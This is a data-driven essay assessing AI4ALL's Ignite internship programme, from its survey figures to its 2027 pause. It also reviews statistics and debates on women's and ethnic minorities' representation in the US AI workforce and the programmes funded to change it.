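The 152 students who found internships are 65% of those who answered the survey, but only about 10% of the 1,504 accepted, which would be the true rate if none of the 1,271 who didn't answer found one. If 30% of them did, the true rate was about 35%. People with good news are probably more likely to answer a survey about their careers, so the true rate is probably below 65%, but these figures don't show how far below.

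The 10% estimate is too low. The 800 students accepted in autumn 2025 had hardly had time to finish the course, let alone find an internship through it. Without them, the 152 would be about 22% of the remaining 704. That figure is also rough, because the survey may have included students who joined before July 2024 and excluded those who dropped out.

AI4ALL also gives internship rates for four groups and how much each rate has changed since 2024. It does not give the number of people in each group, but only one set of whole numbers fits all four percentages and the overall total of 152 out of 233. The table shows those numbers and the 2024 rates calculated from the reported changes.

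| Respondents | Rate in 2024 | Latest rate | Number with internships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and non-binary students who are not black, Latino or Indigenous | 53.5% | 67.9% | 53 of 78 |
| Black, Latino and Indigenous students who are not women or non-binary | 43.7% | 65.7% | 44 of 67 |
| Women and non-binary students who are black, Latino or Indigenous | 37.2% | 49.0% | 25 of 51 |
| All other students | 63.9% | 81.1% | 30 of 37 |

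AI4ALL presents this as progress for everyone, and the rate did rise in every group. An easier job market probably doesn't explain the rise, since Peters, Doane and Glickman, writing for AI4ALL in 2026, cite 7% unemployment among recent computer science graduates, one of the highest rates for any subject. But the two surveys reached different people, so the rise could reflect a better programme, better-prepared students or a change in who answered.

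However, students outside the target groups did best, at 81.1%, and women and non-binary students who are black, Latino or Indigenous did worst, at 49.0%. The gap between these two groups grew from 26.7 percentage points to 32.1. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 88 people in the two groups (p is about 0.002).

Ignite did not necessarily serve one group worse than another, since the students may have differed in their year of study, university or previous experience, and employers may have discriminated. But students who took the same course had very different success afterwards, which suggests that training alone does not remove whatever holds some of them back. Even if students from under-represented groups don't have the same chance of a job as everyone else, Ignite could still make the workforce more diverse, because the great majority of its places went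 to them.

### A fairer comparison

AI4ALL also claims that its graduates "get hired at 2x national rate". In a 2025 poll, 68% of the former students polled had found a technology internship or a full-time job. AI4ALL compares this with a figure from the education company Cengage, which found that 30% of recent US graduates had found jobs in their field.

These percentages measure different things. A second-year student with a ten-week internship counts as a success in AI4ALL's figure but would not appear in the national one, because she has not graduated. The national figure also covers every subject, including many that don't lead to an obvious profession. And AI4ALL's students had applied for a demanding course to get an internship, so they were probably more determined than the average graduate even before the course began.

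The students on the waiting list are a much better comparison group. Lee wrote that the 600 students on it in autumn 2025 were "every bit as motivated and ready" as those who got in, and that AI4ALL lacked room for them. If she is right, their results show roughly how the accepted students would have done without Ignite. Suppose AI4ALL followed up both groups and found that 65% of the accepted students and 55% of those on the waiting list had internships a year later. The programme's effect would then be about 10 percentage points, because about 55% of the accepted students would have had internships anyway. With 600 people in each group, and answers from nearly all of them, a survey could reliably detect an effect of about eight points.

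If staff had accepted the strongest applicants first, this comparison would still make Ignite look more effective than it was. AI4ALL could avoid that by drawing lots among all the applicants it considered good enough, which is also a fair way to allocate places when there are too few. It would have to count everyone who was offered a place, including those who dropped out, since those who finish a course are often those who would have done well without it. An outside evaluator would also help. Girls Who Code, a similar charity, arranged one for its free online summer programmes, as AIR's *Girls Who Code Impact Evaluation Study* describes.

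### New wording, and no Ignite in 2027

AI4ALL has changed how it describes its purpose. In 2017 it was "working to increase diversity and inclusion in artificial intelligence", and it wanted the people who create AI to represent the general population. In early 2025 AI4ALL (2025) spoke of "a more inclusive, human-centered discipline". By the end of that year its mission was to ensure that the next generation of AI leaders "reflects humanity", and in 2026 it became "to develop leaders who shape AI for human good". Unlike the earlier versions, the latest is about what AI's builders do rather than who they are, so a programme could fulfil it without a diverse group of students.

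The description of Ignite changed in the same direction. AI4ALL's current page about Ignite no longer names any groups that the programme is meant for. But AI4ALL still says that the industry "lacks voices that reflect humanity, which leads to biased outcomes", which is close to what Gates said in 2017. And the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, advertised the 2026 course, in *AI4LL Ignite 2026 summer program*, as particularly for students from communities that the technology industry had historically excluded.

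In its report for 2024 and 2025, AI4ALL gives "political headwinds and shifting signals from employers" as a reason to adapt quickly and listen to students, and does not connect them with the new wording. AI4ALL changed the wording while many American companies were retreating from diversity programmes, but the timing alone doesn't show why.

According to the same report, AI4ALL planned to enlarge Ignite in 2026, redesign its mentoring and test a new programme for people early in their careers. Lee wanted to reach the 600 students on the waiting list "and then the next 1,500". The job site Indeed agreed to support Ignite and the new programme. When AI4ALL appointed Carlos Pignataro, a former Cisco executive, to its board in 2026, it said it was entering its "next phase of growth".

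The 2026 course began on 12 May. The week after its students presented their projects, the board published a message titled "AI4ALL's Next Chapter". AI4ALL now says on the Ignite page that it will not run the programme in 2027 and is "rethinking the program for the future". By then Ignite had enrolled more than 2,000 undergraduates from over 170 colleges and universities. The pause applies only to Ignite, and AI4ALL's council of university teachers has since published its recommendations on teaching responsible AI.

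## Who works in AI now, and whether training programmes can change it

Gates and Li were talking about everyone who builds AI, a wider group than the few thousand people AI4ALL has taught. Several organisations count this workforce, and their figures differ because they count different people.

### Women

The highest figure comes from LinkedIn, which counts members who list AI skills or an AI job on their profiles. By this measure, women made up 34.3% of US AI talent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The same report includes a narrower count by the data company Zeki, which covers only people with visible results, such as research papers, datasets and new models. Zeki found 220,520 such people in the United States, of whom 27.7% were women.

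LinkedIn also found that women were 26% of new hires into AI roles in the United States in 2025 and half of other new hires, according to WomenTech Network's guide to these statistics. HR Brew's headline, *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds*, wrongly applies the figure to existing staff, though the article's text does not. Women's share of the workforce should eventually fall if they are a third of it but only a quarter of new hires, though the two figures may describe different groups, because people can list AI skills without working mainly in AI.

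The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers graduates of US and Canadian computing departments that award doctorates. Zweben and Bizot (2018) report the same survey for 2016–17, and Campus Technology's *Data Challenges and Retention Offer Barriers to Equity in CS Education* (2018) gives a national figure for bachelor's degrees in 2016.

| Group counted | Women, latest figure | Women, earlier figure |
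|---|---|---|
| US LinkedIn members with AI skills or jobs | 34.3% (2025) | Little change since 2016 in most countries |
| US AI authors and inventors | 27.7% (2025) | Little change since 2010 in almost every country |
| New hires into US AI roles | 26% (2025) | No figure |
| Computer science bachelor's graduates | 25.1% (2024–25) | 18% (2016) |
| Computer science doctoral graduates | 23.6% (2024–25) | 18.3% (2016–17) |
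| Executives at AI companies in 27 countries | 13% (2026) | No figure |

Only the graduate figures have clearly risen since Gates and Li spoke. The two bachelor's figures come from different sets of colleges, but the rise is probably real. In departments that answered the survey every year, women's share of computer science undergraduates rose from 20.7% in 2020 to 23.3% in 2024, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bachelor's Programs*. That growth may have stopped in 2025, when the number of women enrolled in those departments fell by 6% and total enrolment fell by 4.1%. The association's *Doctoral Programs* found almost no change in women's share of doctoral graduates over the past five years.

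Women were 18% of authors at leading AI conferences in 2019. Comparing this with Zeki's 27.7% would overstate progress in research, because Zeki's figure includes many people who have never published at those conferences. Zeki's own figures have hardly changed.

### Ethnicity and nationality

Asian residents earned 29.4% of computer science bachelor's degrees in 2024–25, white residents 25.4% and foreign students 14%, by the Computing Research Association's count. Foreign students earned half of the doctorates. These figures don't fit the way people often describe the AI workforce, as mostly white. Colorlines, for example, called the industry "overwhelmingly populated by White people and men" in 2019. The figures don't cover company leaders, who may well be whiter than new graduates.

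Black and Hispanic people are scarce at every level. Black students earned 3.6% of the bachelor's degrees and Hispanic students earned 8.3%. Zweben and Bizot's figures, which leave out foreign students and anyone whose ethnicity was unknown, cover 540 computer science doctorates in 2016–17. Black graduates earned 10 of them and Hispanic graduates 24. In 2024–25, they earned 14 and 26 out of 537. The number of black or Hispanic women fell from six to five, although the total number of women rose from 291 to 414. The later survey has more graduates of unknown ethnicity, so it may miss a few black or Hispanic graduates, but there is no sign of a large change.

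The claim that the workforce is homogeneous therefore holds for sex, and for the near-absence of some ethnic groups. It doesn't hold for nationality.

### Training people or keeping them

The case for pipeline programmes is that companies cannot hire people who never trained. The figures for women support this, because by far the largest drop in their share comes before graduation. Women earn nearly 60% of all US degrees but only about a quarter of computer science bachelor's degrees. Their share is similar at later stages, at 24% of new doctoral students, 23.6% of doctoral graduates and 27.7% of AI authors and inventors. These figures come from different people counted at about the same time, not from one group followed through their careers.

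Much of the imbalance arises before university. A study that Campus Technology reported in 2018 found that by high school, computer science was already "predominately the domain of White boys". When AI4ALL switched to undergraduates in 2022, it therefore moved away from the age at which it could have made the most difference, although its first camp had mostly attracted girls who were already set on computer science.

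Black and Hispanic students may face a second problem at university. Black students are 6.0% of computer science undergraduates but 3.6% of graduates, and Hispanic students are 11.5% of undergraduates but 8.3% of graduates. There is no such gap for women. Perhaps more black and Hispanic students have enrolled recently and have yet to graduate, or more of them leave. The Computing Research Association's *The Mixed News on Diversity and the Enrollment Surge* found that the share of women and under-represented minorities shrank between introductory and advanced courses. But introductory courses also attract students from other subjects who never meant to continue, so dropping out doesn't explain all of that decline.

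The main reply to the pipeline argument is that training more people achieves little if workplaces drive them away. In *Discriminating Systems*, a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) said that AI had a diversity crisis despite "decades of concern and investment". They linked bias in AI products to the way AI companies treat their staff, writing that in both cases "the costs of bias, harassment, and discrimination are borne by the same people" (quoted in Guynn's news report). They concluded that biased products and the lack of workforce diversity could not be fixed separately. The quick repairs to face-analysis programs after *Gender Shades* count against their claim about products.

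West and colleagues also argued that diversity work concentrates on women in general and so favours white women. The doctoral figures partly support this, since none of the increase in women's doctorates since 2016–17 went to women recorded as black or Hispanic. But white women earned only 12 more, while resident Asian women earned 20 more and foreign women 63 more.

Their point about power is stronger. A company can hire many women as junior engineers while the same men decide what it builds. CIO Dive reports that LinkedIn found women's share of the workforce to be about 5 percentage points lower at AI companies than elsewhere, and their share of top executives about 15 points lower. Undergraduate courses can't narrow the executive gap for many years, and perhaps not even then if women leave or aren't promoted.

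Women's low share of senior jobs doesn't prove that they are leaving the field, though. At universities, women are 28.3% of assistant professors in computing and 20.3% of full professors, according to the Computing Research Association's survey. Most full professors began their careers decades ago, when fewer women entered the field. In departments that answered the survey every year, women's share of full professors rose from 16.1% in 2020 to 20.1% in 2025, as you would expect if women who joined earlier were being promoted. To find out how many leave, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

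Millions of dollars went into attracting women to science and engineering degrees in California, but CalMatters (2025) found that women's share of computer science degrees there rose only from about 16% to 23% between 2009–10 and 2022–23. Hans Johnson, who did the analysis, said the numbers "haven't changed much at all". That seems a little harsh, since the share grew by almost half, but at this pace women would need about another 50 years to reach parity. Nobody knows what the share would have been without the spending, so its effect is unclear.

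### What Gates funded next

Gates continued to fund training after AI4ALL. In 2022 Pivotal Ventures and other donors gave $26 million to Break Through Tech, which was starting a free 18-month AI programme for computer science students from under-represented groups. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA to Host Regional Artificial Intelligence Program* (2022) describes an eight-week summer course, a year of projects set by companies, and help finding internships. Students also receive a stipend, because those who support themselves often can't afford to give up paid work. The pilot had 40 students, all women.

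Pivotal later committed $150 million to helping women at work. Part of it went to the Center for Inclusive Computing at Northeastern University, which Pivotal had first funded in 2019. The centre pays university departments to change how they teach, for example so that beginners can keep up with students who learned to code at school. This partly addresses the complaint that pipeline programmes try to change recruits but not institutions. Pivotal also said it wanted to "build healthier workplaces".

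The two programmes differ greatly in scale. By Stanford HAI's count, about 121,000 people earned US bachelor's degrees in subjects related to AI software in 2024, and 27% of them were women. Very few students take a degree called artificial intelligence, so the count follows a White House list that also includes subjects such as computer programming and applied mathematics. If the number of men stayed the same, raising women's share by one percentage point would take about 1,700 more women every year who would otherwise have studied something else. Reaching half would take about 56,000.

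A programme as small as Ignite can't noticeably change the workforce, though it can matter a great deal to its students. Even if all of its roughly 2,000 students had been women who became AI authors or inventors instead of doing other work, women's share of that group in the United States would have risen only from 27.7% to 28.3%.

Northeastern's centre is large enough to do so. Its 97 partner colleges include those that taught 23.3% of the students who earned US undergraduate computing degrees in 2023. Northeastern University's *Grant from Pivotal Ventures allows Northeastern's CIC to expand AI and computing* reports that the number of women majoring in computing grew by 64% and the number of men by 38% between autumn 2019 and autumn 2023 at colleges that had worked with the centre for at least two years.

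This growth came while women's share was rising elsewhere too. If women were 20.7% of computing students at these colleges to begin with, the growth would have taken them to about 23.7%. In the Computing Research Association's departments, women went from 20.7% to 23.3% over four years, almost the same increase. The comparison is rough, because the starting share is an assumption and some departments may belong to both groups, but it suggests that the centre accounts for little of the rise.

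Black and Hispanic students at the partner colleges did better. The number of black women in computing grew by 136%, black men by 99%, Hispanic women by 116% and Hispanic men by 69%. Northeastern compares these figures with overall growth at the same colleges, not with growth among black and Hispanic students at colleges it didn't help. The centre could make the second comparison fairly easily, because it works with so many colleges.

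Visa policy and the job market may change the AI workforce faster than any of these programmes. Foreign students earned 67% of US master's degrees related to AI software in 2024, so a change in visa policy could quickly alter who works in AI. Having fewer jobs for young developers also makes it harder for any course to turn students into engineers. Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024.

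### Programmes for particular groups

Some people object to the aim of these programmes. They consider it discrimination to favour an applicant because of her sex or ethnicity, whatever the average for her group, and believe places should go to individuals on merit. President Trump took this position in January 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to end their diversity programmes.

This disagreement is about what is fair to each applicant, so workforce counts can't settle it. A boy from a poor family who loses a place to a richer girl has a reasonable complaint, even if women are scarce in AI. But applicants of equal talent don't all arrive with the same preparation. Only 57.5% of US high schools offer a computer science class, according to Northeastern University. Without asking anyone's sex or ethnicity, a programme could give priority to people whose schools taught no computing, or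 teach beginners of every background properly. Such a programme might do less for women, since many girls don't choose the subject even when their schools offer it.

Federal money for this kind of work has become less certain. AccessComputing, a University of Washington project that supports disabled people in computing, changed its scope in late 2025 to fit the new priorities of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal funder of research and education. The NSF has since told the project that it will not receive its 2027 payment. AccessComputing has decided to protect its staff, which leaves little money for events, small grants and student travel. It hasn't reported a reason for the NSF's cut, which may have more to do with budgets than with diversity policy.

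Northeastern's centre has also received $5.8 million from the NSF. If that support ends too, some of Gates's money may only replace public funding.
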